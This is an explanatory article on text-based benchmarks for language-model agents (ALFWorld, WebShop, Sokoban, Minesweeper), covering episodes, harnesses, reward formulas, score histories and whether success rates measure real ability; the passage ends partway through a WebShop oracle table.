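# Text-based agent benchmarks: what success on ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and Minesweeper shows about language-model agents

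## How a language model is tested in a text environment

ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and Minesweeper are text environments in which researchers test language models as agents. A program describes a situation in words or symbols, the model responds with an action, and the program works out the result and describes the new situation. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as washing a vegetable and putting it on a table. WebShop is a mock online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits an instruction. Sokoban and Minesweeper are computer games shown as grids of characters. In Sokoban, the agent must push boxes onto marked squares, and in Minesweeper it must open every safe cell without opening a mine.

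An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads an observation (the text the environment shows it) and chooses an action. The usual score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the whole task. Researchers often draw broader conclusions from this score. For example, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses rising scores over repeated attempts as part of its evidence that training taught a model to explore. Whether such conclusions hold depends a good deal on how the test works.

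### One episode, action by action

An episode is one attempt at one task. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a complete ALFWorld episode that a person worked through as an example for a model to imitate. The opening observation places the player in the middle of a room and lists everything the player can walk to, including thirteen cabinets, a countertop, a dining table, a fridge, a microwave, a sink basin and four stove burners. It does not list their contents. The goal follows, in slightly broken English: "put a clean lettuce in diningtable".

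The first action is "go to fridge 1", and the new observation says that the fridge is closed. The player opens it and finds a cup, an egg and two potatoes. The player then goes to the dining table and finds a lettuce among the cutlery. The player takes the lettuce, walks to the sink basin, cleans the lettuce, walks back and puts it down. This eighth action meets the goal, and the episode ends in success. The detour to the fridge used two actions but did no other harm.

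At step t, the model's context is c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), which contains every observation o and action a so far, ending with the newest observation. The model then produces the action a_t, and the environment applies fixed rules to its own record of the room and returns the next observation, o_{t+1}. If the command makes no sense or changes nothing, ALFWorld returns only "Nothing happens" (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), and the agent has to guess what went wrong.

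The harness is the code that connects the model to the environment. It assembles the prompt, keeps the history, extracts the action from the model's reply and enforces the step limit. Harnesses differ in how much they help the model. Yao and colleagues' ALFWorld prompt contains worked examples, and the model has to compose its own commands. Jiang and colleagues add a list of every command the environment will currently accept. For a task that begins in a bedroom and asks for a mug on a desk, that list has 20 entries, from "go to bed 1" to "look". Choosing from 20 valid commands is easier than writing one, yet papers report results from both setups under the name ALFWorld.

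### Success rate, step limits and hidden information

The formula is simple:

success rate = 100% × (episodes in which the agent completed the whole task) ÷ (all episodes)

Success rate counts each episode as one or zero, so an agent that washes the lettuce and leaves it on the countertop scores the same as an agent that never moves. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore also defines a task score, the average reward times 100, which gives credit for partly correct purchases. Its best agent had a task score of 62.4 and a success rate of 28.7%, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

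An episode also needs a step limit in case the agent never finishes the task. Shridhar and colleagues set the limit for ALFWorld at 50 steps, and most later work has kept it. WebShop has no standard limit. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) allows 15 turns and *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) allows 30, so an agent that inspects several products before buying could succeed under the longer limit and run out of turns under the shorter one. Even the ALFWorld limit may be too short for some tasks, since Yao and colleagues note in the ReAct paper that some can take an expert more than 50 steps.

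The environments differ in how much the agent can see. Sokoban is fully observable. The agent sees the entire board, so it could in principle plan every push before making the first. The other three environments are partially observable, meaning the agent sees only part of the true state. It can't see the contents of closed drawers in ALFWorld, pages it hasn't opened in WebShop, or the mines in Minesweeper. In these environments, the agent has to use actions to gather information and then remember what it found. A WebShop agent also never sees the list of product attributes that the environment uses to grade its purchase.

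### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Prompting changes only the text a model receives, not its weights (the numbers it learned in training). In ReAct, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, two worked examples for each type of ALFWorld task and let it write "thoughts" between actions. This enlarged the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. A thought changes nothing in the room, and the environment replies only "OK", but the thought stays in the context and can influence later actions. With the best of six prompts, the agent solved 71% of 134 test games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added retries. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the harness includes the last three notes in the prompt for the next attempt at the same game. This agent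 solved 130 of the 134 games over 12 consecutive trials. That result measures success within k attempts (pass@k), the share of tasks solved at least once in k tries, so it is not comparable to a success rate for a single try.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, usually by training it to produce the action taken at each step of a set of example episodes. For WebShop, Yao and colleagues used 1,012 human shopping sessions. For ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues used a hand-written, rule-based expert. An agent trained to copy the expert's recorded episodes solved only 9% of games in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 22% when the expert instead supplied the right action for situations the agent had reached itself. An agent trained only on flawless play has no examples of recovering from a mistake, which probably explains much of the gap. Models can also supply the examples. In the ReAct experiments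 on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 3,000 successful model-written episodes outperformed every prompting method tried on a 62-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning needs no example episodes. The model plays, the environment gives a reward, and training makes actions from high-reward episodes more likely. Jiang and colleagues give 10 for a success and 0 for a failure. Such a reward does not show which actions led to the result, and *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simply assigns the final reward to every step. In the lettuce episode, the pointless visit to the fridge would get the same reward as the washing. Many recent papers build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model plays the same task several times and training compares the attempts. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward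 minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation about 4.33, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, a problem that *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) addresses.

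Reinforcement learning did not work on ALFWorld at first. Shridhar and colleagues tried it in 2020 but gave up because their agent wrote commands one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its chance of randomly producing a given valid ten-token command was about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Modern language models start from a far better position because they already write plausible commands, and many harnesses now also provide the action list. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) describes ALFWorld as the default testbed for agents that combine reasoning with acting, and attributes a steady rise in success to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

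### The four environments side by side

The table draws on the rules that Jiang and colleagues give for their versions and on the original ALFWorld and WebShop papers.

| Environment | What the agent sees | What it can do | Can it undo mistakes? | What counts as success | What controls difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | A text description of its present location and the result of its last action | Go to, open, close, take, put, heat, cool, clean, switch on, examine | Mostly: it can put a wrong object back, at the cost of steps | The goal holds, e.g. a clean lettuce is on the table | The type of task, and whether the room also occurs in training |
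| WebShop | The instruction and one page of the shop | Type a search, or click a button on the page | Yes, until it clicks "Buy", which ends the episode | The purchase meets every requirement on type, attributes, options and price | No single setting; instructions differ in what they demand |
| Sokoban | The whole board | Move up, down, left or right, pushing one box at a time | Often not: it cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there | Every box stands on a target | Board size, number of boxes, layout of walls |
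| Minesweeper | Opened cells, with counts of neighbouring mines | Open one cell per turn | No: opening a mine ends the episode in failure | Every safe cell is open | Board size and number of mines |

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld to test whether skills learned in text carry over to a simulated robot. WebShop began as a test of language understanding on realistic web pages. Jiang and colleagues credit Sokoban to a 2017 paper by Racanière and colleagues, and Minesweeper to a 2024 study of logic puzzles by Li, Wang and Zhang.

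Papers on agent training then began to use these environments together. In December 2025, Jiang and colleagues used all four to test LaMer, a method that trains a model over several successive attempts at the same task, so that an early failure can help a later attempt. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested RetroAgent on the same four. Their method adds rewards for partial progress and a store of written lessons. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues), published the same month, used ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban but not Minesweeper, and added Tic-Tac-Toe and a simplified form of poker. It also compares its method with LaMer, which is easier to do when papers share environments.

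The models in these papers are small. Jiang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both train Qwen3-4B, an open model (anyone can download its weights) with four billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues use models with seven and eight billion. *TAPO* (2026) reports that its method raises a 1.5-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld success rate under GRPO from 72.8% to 76.4%. Comparisons like this hold the model and the environment fixed and vary the training method, so the tables can show how the method affects success.

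These tables cannot rank the strongest models of late 2026 because they don't include them. *STAPO* (July 2026) still presents GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the state of the art among closed models. *Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026) lists GPT-4o at 48.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.3% on ALFWorld, and takes its baseline results from earlier papers. A small trained model that scores higher than these two has outperformed older general-purpose models working from a prompt alone.

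### Task validity and outcome validity

Even a fair comparison doesn't show what the winning agent is good at. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a score to reflect ability. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the benchmark marks a task as solved if and only if the agent solved it.

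Zhu and colleagues' best-known example comes from tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should look up the rules and refuse. However, the benchmark counts these tasks as successful if the booking records are unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. It scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity, because the idle agent passes without any knowledge of airline tickets, but their checklist also lists it under outcome checks that are too easy to satisfy. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, is a clearer case of failed outcome validity, because a wrong fix can pass the tests that are supposed to catch it.

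The two conditions apply equally to ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and Minesweeper, although these were not among the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited. Outcome validity is nearly guaranteed for the two puzzle games, because a few lines of code can check that every box is on a target or that every safe cell is open. WebShop grades purchases partly by matching text, which leaves more room for error.

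Task validity is harder to ensure. An agent that has the ability being tested can still fail because the step limit is tight or a Minesweeper board forces a guess. An agent can also succeed without the ability. In ALFWorld, one agent might find the lettuce by reasoning that people keep vegetables in fridges and on tables, while another visits every place on the list in order until a lettuce turns up. Both get the same score if they finish within 50 steps.

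## ALFWorld: household tasks played as text games

Each ALFWorld game is a text copy of a scene from ALFRED, a 2020 benchmark for simulated household robots, with the same kinds of furniture and objects. An ALFRED robot sees through a camera and moves by small physical actions, such as stepping forward, turning or tilting the camera. Shridhar and colleagues built the text copies to test their suspicion that a robot would learn chores better if it first practised them in words, much as a person can plan how to wash an apple before seeing the kitchen.

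### How a scene becomes a game

The copying relies on PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is a formal notation for planning problems. PDDL records a situation as a list of facts. It defines each action by the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that change afterwards. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a player who stands at a closed microwave with a mug inside:

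at(player, microwave) ⊗ in(mug, microwave) ⊗ closed(microwave) ⊗ openable(microwave)

The sign ⊗ joins facts that hold together. In this situation "open microwave" is a valid action, and it replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave).

TextWorld, an engine for text games, applies these rules. One component keeps the list of facts up to date, and another turns facts into sentences by filling in templates. A mug inside a closed microwave is already in the list of facts, but the player reads only that the microwave is closed. Once the player opens it, the template for an open container adds the mug. The sentences cover only the player's current location and the result of its last action, so the player also has to walk to an open countertop to learn what is on it.

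The games take place in 120 rooms: 30 kitchens, 30 bedrooms, 30 bathrooms and 30 living rooms. There are six types of task. Of the test games, 140 are set in rooms that also appear in training, and 134 are set in new rooms.

| Task type | Example goal | What the agent does once it has found the object | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put a plate on the coffee table | Carries it to the destination | 790 | 59 |
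| Examine in light | Examine a book under the lamp | Holds it and switches on a lamp | 308 | 31 |
| Clean and place | Clean the knife and put it in the drawer | Washes it at a sink, then carries it over | 650 | 58 |
| Heat and place | Heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | Heats it in a microwave, then carries it over | 459 | 39 |
| Cool and place | Put a cool bottle on the countertop | Cools it in a fridge, then carries it over | 533 | 46 |
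| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in the drawer | Carries it over, then finds a second one | 813 | 41 |

The agent acts through a small set of commands: go to, open, close, take, put, heat, cool, clean and use (which switches on a lamp). It can also look around, examine something or check what it is carrying. Several of these one-line commands replace a series of physical movements in the simulator. "Go to fridge 1" replaces the steps and turns needed to get around the furniture, and the command to heat a potato replaces putting it in the microwave and starting the machine.

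An agent can fail in ALFWorld because of how it words a command. For years the game accepted "put apple 1 in/on table 1" but rejected the same command with only "in" or "on". *StateAct* (2024) describes language models making this mistake, and notes that the December 2024 release of ALFWorld replaced the command with "move apple 1 to table 1". Scores from before and after that release therefore come from slightly different versions of the game.

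### A cleaning game, step by step

Shridhar and colleagues print a complete cleaning game set in a bathroom. The opening text lists 17 places, including six drawers, two sinks and a bathtub, and gives the goal "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin". The player has to work out from this goal, which does not mention a sink, that it must find a cloth, wash it and then carry it to the bath.

The player starts at drawer 5, which is closed. Choosing a drawer seems to take some knowledge of where people keep cloths, and opening it depends on realizing that a closed container may hide the object. The drawer holds only a candle, so the player has to give up that guess and look elsewhere. It closes the drawer, which the game does not require, and goes to the countertop, where the game lists two cloths, a soap bottle and another candle. The player needs to notice that the search is over. It takes cloth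 1, although cloth 2 would also work because the goal names only a kind of object.

The player uses the next two commands to go to a sink and clean the cloth, which seems to require knowing what sinks are for. It then has to remember the rest of the goal. It walks to the bathtub, puts the cloth in and reads "You won!" after nine commands.

A first-time player does use these skills. However, the last five steps (take the object, go to a sink, clean it, go to the destination, put it down) would finish almost any cleaning game with only the names changed, so an agent that has practised on hundreds of cleaning games can learn them as a routine. The search varies most from game to game, but *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* shows that even the search can follow a fixed order.

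Tasks with two objects depend more on memory. In another printed game, the player must bring two remote controls to an armchair. It finds the first on a side table and delivers it, then checks a dresser, another side table and a sofa before it finds the second. An agent that forgets which places it has visited could spend many of its 50 steps searching them again.

### BUTLER and the move from text to the simulator

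BUTLER, the agent in the 2020 paper, was designed to work in both the text game and the simulator. Its "brain" reads text and writes commands. In the simulator, a vision system detects objects in the camera image and reports them in the same kind of sentence the text game uses, and a controller turns each command into movements. The brain can therefore stay the same when the agent moves from the game to the simulator.

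Shridhar and colleagues trained the brain on text games of all six types and then tested it under increasingly difficult conditions:

| Test | Success in rooms seen in training | Success in unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| Simulator, with perfect vision and navigation | 37% | 26% |
| Simulator, with BUTLER's own vision and navigation | 19% | 10% |
| The same, with goals phrased by people | 8% | 3% |

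The second row removes vision and navigation errors by giving the agent the true list of objects and letting it jump straight to each place it names. The agent still scores 3 points lower in seen rooms and 9 points lower in unseen ones than in the text game. Physical constraints are the likely reason. The text game lets the player put certain objects into any container, whereas in the simulator a large pot does not fit into a small microwave.

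Using BUTLER's own vision and navigation causes the largest drop, another 18 points in seen rooms and 16 in unseen ones. The detector misses or mislabels objects, and the robot collides with things even though its controller starts with a map of the furniture and only has to find a path across it. A robot that also had to explore and map the room would presumably do worse.

How much each cause matters depends on the task. An agent trained only on heating tasks solved 83% of text games in unseen rooms, 60% of the simulator tasks when given perfect vision and navigation, and 16% when using its own vision and navigation. For cooling tasks, the three figures were 91%, 27% and 19%, so most of the drop from the text games to the simulator remained even with perfect vision and navigation.

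The last row of the table shows results for goals that people wrote in their own words. BUTLER had trained on goals written from templates, two for each type of task. The human-written goals for the same tasks used 66 verbs and 189 nouns that don't occur in those templates, such as "chill", "rinse" and "rag", and BUTLER's success rate fell by more than half. Results again varied among agents trained on a single task type. In unseen rooms, success on cleaning tasks was 22% with either kind of goal, while success on heating tasks fell from 16% to 5%.

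These numbers are low, but they gave some support to the original idea. In a separate comparison that gave agents perfect vision and navigation, an agent trained only in text solved 34.3% of simulator tasks in unseen rooms, while one trained only in the simulator solved 23.1%. In seen rooms, the simulator-trained agent did better, solving 33.6% to the text-trained agent's 27.1%. Text training was also about seven times faster because it did not need to render images or simulate physics.

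Most later work uses only the text half of ALFWorld, so the scores below belong in the first row of the table above. Scores drop in the other rows, which is a reason not to read the text-only results as success rates for a household robot.

### Why reinforcement learning failed in 2020 and worked later

Shridhar and colleagues gave up on reinforcement learning because BUTLER's brain received too few rewards to learn from. It wrote commands one token at a time, so it had almost no chance of producing a valid one by luck.

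The team trained early agents to choose from a list of valid commands, which TextWorld can supply at any moment. They dropped this method because the agents quickly overfitted, without learning what objects are for or what has to happen before an action, and then solved no tasks in the simulator. The simulator also has no text engine to supply such a list. When the team tried to build the list by filling in command templates, some situations produced thousands of candidates. They instead trained agents to imitate a rule-based expert.

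Several of these objections matter less if the agent only has to play the text game. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, put the action list into the prompt at every step. In their example, an agent looking for a mug stands at a dining table and gets a list of about 35 actions. Seven are "take" commands, one for each object on the table, so the list also reveals what is there. An agent that picked at random from this list would always make a valid move, so some early attempts can succeed and training has something to reinforce.

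Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, also refines how training assigns credit. In ordinary GRPO, every action in an episode gets the same advantage. GiGPO looks for moments when several attempts at the same game reached an identical situation, and compares what the agent did next. Each action receives a second score based on its discounted return:

R_t = Σ γ^(k−t) r_k, with the sum running from step t to the end of the episode and γ = 0.95

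Suppose three attempts visit the same countertop. One succeeds five steps later, one takes a detour and succeeds nine steps later, and one fails. With a reward of 10 for success, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, and ignoring the small penalty for invalid commands, the returns are 10 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 7.7, 10 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 6.3 and 0. Training therefore favours the direct route over the detour, although both attempts succeeded. The final advantage adds this step-level comparison to the usual comparison between whole episodes.

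The success rate of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 14.8% to 90.8% with this method. Feng and colleagues also tracked how often a smaller model's eight attempts at a game passed through the same situations. Early in training, many attempts got stuck in loops and invalid actions. By the end, most situations recurred about six to eight times, which the researchers interpret as all eight attempts behaving consistently. The agent had settled on a policy that worked in most games, which is what the reward encourages and also what one would expect if the agent had learned a routine.

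The models changed as well as the action list. Language models already trained on a great deal of English can learn the command format from a few examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, just 42 expert demonstrations and no action list, and it solved 40% of games in unseen rooms. They then let the model play and fine-tuned it on the games it won, which raised the figure to 60%.

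Both set-ups are still in use. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) includes the list in its prompts. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tests agents with and without the list. Without the list, the prompt gives only general forms such as "heat (object) with (receptacle)", and the agent has to fill in the names.

### From 35% to above 90%

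A language model passed 90% on ALFWorld within months of the original paper, long before the agents of 2025 and 2026. In the same 2021 study, Micheli and Fleuret fine-tuned another copy of GPT-2 on the full set of 3,553 expert demonstrations, and it solved 91% of games in seen rooms and 95% in unseen ones. An agent from the 2020 paper trained on the same number of demonstrations solved about 10%. The main difference was that GPT-2 had already been trained on English text, although it could also process more of the game's history at once.

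The GPT-2 model had 345 million parameters. PaLM-540B is more than a thousand times larger, but reached only 71% with the ReAct prompt and no training on the game. This suggests that training on ALFWorld raises the score more than size or general ability does.

Prompted models have since done much better in some harnesses. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 61% for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with a ReAct prompt, and 97% when a graph-based method guides its choice of actions. DeepSeek-R1 also reached 97% with that method. The paper gives no ReAct score for DeepSeek-R1 because, with that prompt, the model produced commands the game could not recognise and got stuck in loops of invalid actions.

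Smaller models without training can still score very low. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Gemma-4-26B solved only 20.1% of games with ReAct. It solved 95.8% of the simple pick-and-place games and 23.5% of those with two objects, but none of the cleaning, heating, cooling and lamp games. The pick-and-place result shows that the model can search and follow a goal, so its failure on the four types that need a sink, an appliance or a lamp looks more like a specific obstacle, perhaps in how it tried to use these things, than a general inability to plan. The paper's method raised the same model to 74.2% on cleaning and 95.2% on cooling.

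Since 2025, the highest scores by small models have come from training. In *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Ji and colleagues (2025) used no human demonstrations and gave a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. They report a score of 97.78%, and one three to four points lower in unseen environments. They take this as evidence of "genuine environmental understanding". That conclusion is hard to draw from the score alone, because GPT-2, a much weaker model, had come close to the same figure by imitating a rule-based program.

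*Depth Before Breadth* reaches 96.1% with a seven-billion-parameter model and 90.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model by training backwards from the end of a successful run. The agent first practises from a point near the end, such as the moment in the bathroom game when the player already holds the clean cloth. Once the agent reliably finishes from there, training moves the starting point a few steps earlier, and this repeats until the agent can play from the beginning. A later stage adds situations that the agent reaches through its own exploration, since it would otherwise know only the path of the original run.

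Simpler training can do nearly as well. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) reports a 94.1% success rate in unseen rooms for a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the expert's successful games. The prompt listed general command templates but not the actions available at each step. The researchers describe the standard test as nearly saturated, meaning it leaves little room for a better agent to show its advantage.

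| Year | Agent | How it learned the game | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BUTLER (Shridhar and colleagues) | Imitation of a rule-based expert | 35% |
| 2021 | GPT-2, 345 million parameters (Micheli and Fleuret) | Fine-tuning on 3,553 expert games | 95% |
| 2022 | PaLM-540B (Yao and colleagues) | Worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B (Feng and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning with an action list | 90.8% |
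| 2025 | Embodied Planner-R1 (Fei and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning without human demonstrations | 97.8% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-235B (*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*) | No training; graph-based guidance | 97% |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B (Ferraz and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on successful expert games | 94.1% |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B (*Depth Before Breadth*) | Reinforcement learning, starting near the goal | 96.1% |

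These scores come from different harnesses, so the order of the top few agents means little. The rule-based expert that comes with ALFWorld is a more useful reference point. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* reports that the expert solves 90.3% of games in unseen rooms. It falls short of 100% even though it can read the game's hidden facts directly, so outperforming it is less impressive than it sounds. Ferraz and colleagues' model could outperform the expert that taught it partly because they discarded the games that the expert had failed.

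### What the game leaves out

*EPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language-model agents, describes ALFWorld as a test of embodied reasoning in a "visually-rich environment". That description fits the simulator but not the text game, which gives the agent the name and number of every visible object, so it doesn't have to recognize objects in images. When Shridhar and colleagues replaced BUTLER's text observations with image features in the simulator, success in unseen rooms fell from 10.1% to 6.0% with one vision system and 4.5% with another. *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained models on ALFWorld images, but these models also received a text description with each image.

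The text games also leave out motor control. Every valid command succeeds, so the text agent cannot bump into a table, drop a plate or fail to grasp a cloth.

The standard games also test very little understanding of how people talk, because each type of task has only two goal templates. Micheli and Fleuret tested their GPT-2 model in the text game with both template goals and goals that people had written, such as "Rinse the egg to put it in the microwave". In unseen rooms, it solved 95% of games with template goals and 57% with human-written ones. In seen rooms, it solved 91% and 42%. Current models can recognize far more ways of phrasing a request, so their scores would probably drop less, but testing them on template goals cannot confirm this.

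Finally, most mistakes in ALFWorld set the agent back only a step or two. ALFRED included an action that can't be undone, slicing food, but Shridhar and colleagues left the slicing tasks out of ALFWorld, along with those that involve portable containers such as bowls. Some prompts, including the one in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, still list the slice command, but none of the six task types requires it.

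## WebShop: buying a product that fits an instruction

A WebShop agent can search and browse until it runs out of steps, but the program grades only the final purchase, by comparing the product with the instruction.

### The shop and its search engine

Yao and colleagues filled the shop with 1,181,436 real products from amazon.com, in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote 12,087 instructions for 15 cents each. Each worker saw one product with its attributes and buying options and, without copying the whole title, wrote an instruction that should lead a shopping assistant to it. The instructions average 16 words. The researchers randomly selected 500 of them for testing.

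The shop has four types of page. The search page has a search box, and the results page lists ten products at a time. The item page shows one product with its price, its options (such as size and colour) and the "Buy" button. The item-detail page has further text, such as the description. On the search page the agent writes its own query, for example search[Red shoes]. On every other page it chooses from the buttons shown, for example choose[Size 9].

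The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It always returns the same 50 products for the same query, spread over five pages. Because it matches words, not meanings, the shopper has to guess how sellers describe their products. When Yao and colleagues used whole instructions as queries, the product each instruction was written for appeared on the first page nearly a third of the time and was missing from the 50 results more than half the time.

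One instruction in the WebShop paper is to buy white blackout shades that are 66 inches wide, 66 inches high and easy to install. A human shopper first searched for "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height", looked at one product and went back. The shopper then searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades", which is closer to how sellers write measurements, and found a suitable product. After choosing the size and colour, the shopper bought it, earning the full score of 1 in eight actions. The best of the trained agents searched once, with one of the measurements wrong, then opened a product and bought it without choosing any options, which earned a score of 0.2.

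### How the program grades a purchase

The reward is a number between 0 and 1:

r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) ÷ (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U stands for what the instruction asks for and Y for what the agent bought. U_att is the set of requested attributes, such as "waterproof", and Y_att is the set listed for the purchased product in the shop's database. The first term counts the attributes in both sets, and the second does the same for options. The third is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the total number of requirements, so the fraction is the share that the purchase meets.

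The factor r_type lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which can both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two. The program compares the bought product's category and the nouns in its title with those of the target product, then sets r_type to 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0. The paper's appendix seems to state the condition for 0.5 backwards, because read literally it would halve the reward for buying the product that the instruction describes.

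In the paper's main example, a shopper wants a "black-and-blue sneaker that is good in rain weather", with "puffy soles", for less than 90 dollars. The program turns this into four requirements: two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one colour option and a price limit. The table applies the formula to some possible purchases.

| Purchase | Requirements met | r_type | Reward | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
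| The right shoe in black and blue, for 80 dollars | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| The same shoe, with no colour chosen | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| The right shoe and colour, for 95 dollars | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| A soft-soled shoe that is not waterproof, with no colour chosen | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| A different kind of product that meets all four requirements | 4 of 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | No |

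Success requires a reward of exactly 1. The shoe with no colour chosen therefore counts as 75 towards the average task score and as 0 towards the success rate. An agent that made only this mistake in every episode would have a task score of 75 and a success rate of 0%.

A missing option lowers the score less when the instruction contains more requirements. In *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to buy a youth garment in dark heather, size 4t. It selected the size and the age group but not the colour, and scored 0.90, which is consistent with missing one of ten requirements. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) includes an episode in which a men's shirt earned 0.727 although it did not come in the requested colour or size. The success rate is probably a more useful measure than the score for a buyer who needs the right colour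 and size.

Lower scores can be broken down in the same way. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) shows how a purchase that scored 0.4 was graded. The product was of the right type and within the price limit, but it had only half of the requested attributes and none of the options. An instruction with two attributes and two options would give this score, since (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.4.

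The two measures can also rank agents differently. Yu and colleagues trained the same model with several versions of their training objective. One version had a task score of 74.7 and a success rate of 55.6%, while another had a task score of 73.7 but a success rate of 60.0%.

### What agents and people scored in 2022

Yao and colleagues compared their agents with a simple rule and with paid human shoppers. The rule was to paste the whole instruction into the search box and buy the first result without choosing any options.

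| Shopper | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Agent trained to imitate human sessions | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| The same agent after reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Average human | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Expert human | 82.1 | 59.6% |
| Best single worker | 87.4 | 69.5% |

The rule gets almost half of the available task score without reading a product page. This is a good reason to be careful about interpreting task scores in the 40s or 50s as partial competence.

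The imitation agent used one language model to write queries and another to choose buttons. When the researchers replaced the second model's pre-trained weights with random ones, the success rate fell by nearly two-thirds. As with GPT-2 on ALFWorld, much of the agent's ability came from pre-training on text.

Reinforcement learning raised the task score by 2.5 points but slightly lowered the success rate. The average episode shrank from 9.4 steps to fewer than five, as the agent searched less and looked at fewer products. Its scores for attributes, type and price rose, but its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9, compared with 73.9 for experts. The graded reward probably encouraged the shorter searches, because a roughly suitable product already earns most of the reward and further searching can add little. Some recent papers train on strict success instead. Yu and colleagues give 10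 for a perfect purchase and 0 for any other, and *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) also uses an all-or-nothing reward.

Options remain a common source of failure. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 62 failed episodes by cause. In half of them the agent bought broadly the right product in the wrong size, colour or quantity, and in 15% it bought something from the wrong category. In another failure, the agent clicked "Buy Now" on a page where the button did not work, got an error message and repeated the click until it ran out of steps. Clicking "Prev" would have taken it back to the item page, where the purchase works.

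Other agents fail differently. *TSBPO* (2026) reports 568 failures in 3,000 episodes, and 256 of those failures hit the limit of 15 actions. Almost all of this agent's actions were valid, so it was probably still searching or comparing products when it reached the limit.

*SkillPyramid* (2026), which tries to extract general skills from an agent's past episodes, found that these skills help less in WebShop than in ALFWorld. An ALFWorld agent can reuse a procedure such as "find, clean, deliver". The WebShop procedure is short (search, open, choose, buy), and most of the difficulty is in the details of each instruction. General advice sometimes hurt performance by dropping a rare word that the search needed. WebShop success is therefore better evidence of careful reading and matching than of long-range planning.

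### The oracle test

An agent can fail because its search doesn't return a suitable product or because it picks the wrong product from the results. To distinguish these failures, Yao and colleagues used an oracle, a program that can see the hidden attributes and the reward function. For each query, the oracle goes through all the search results, tries every combination of options and buys whatever earns the highest reward. This takes hundreds or thousands of steps per episode, so the oracle is useful for diagnosis but doesn't represent realistic shopping.

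| Query given to the oracle | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
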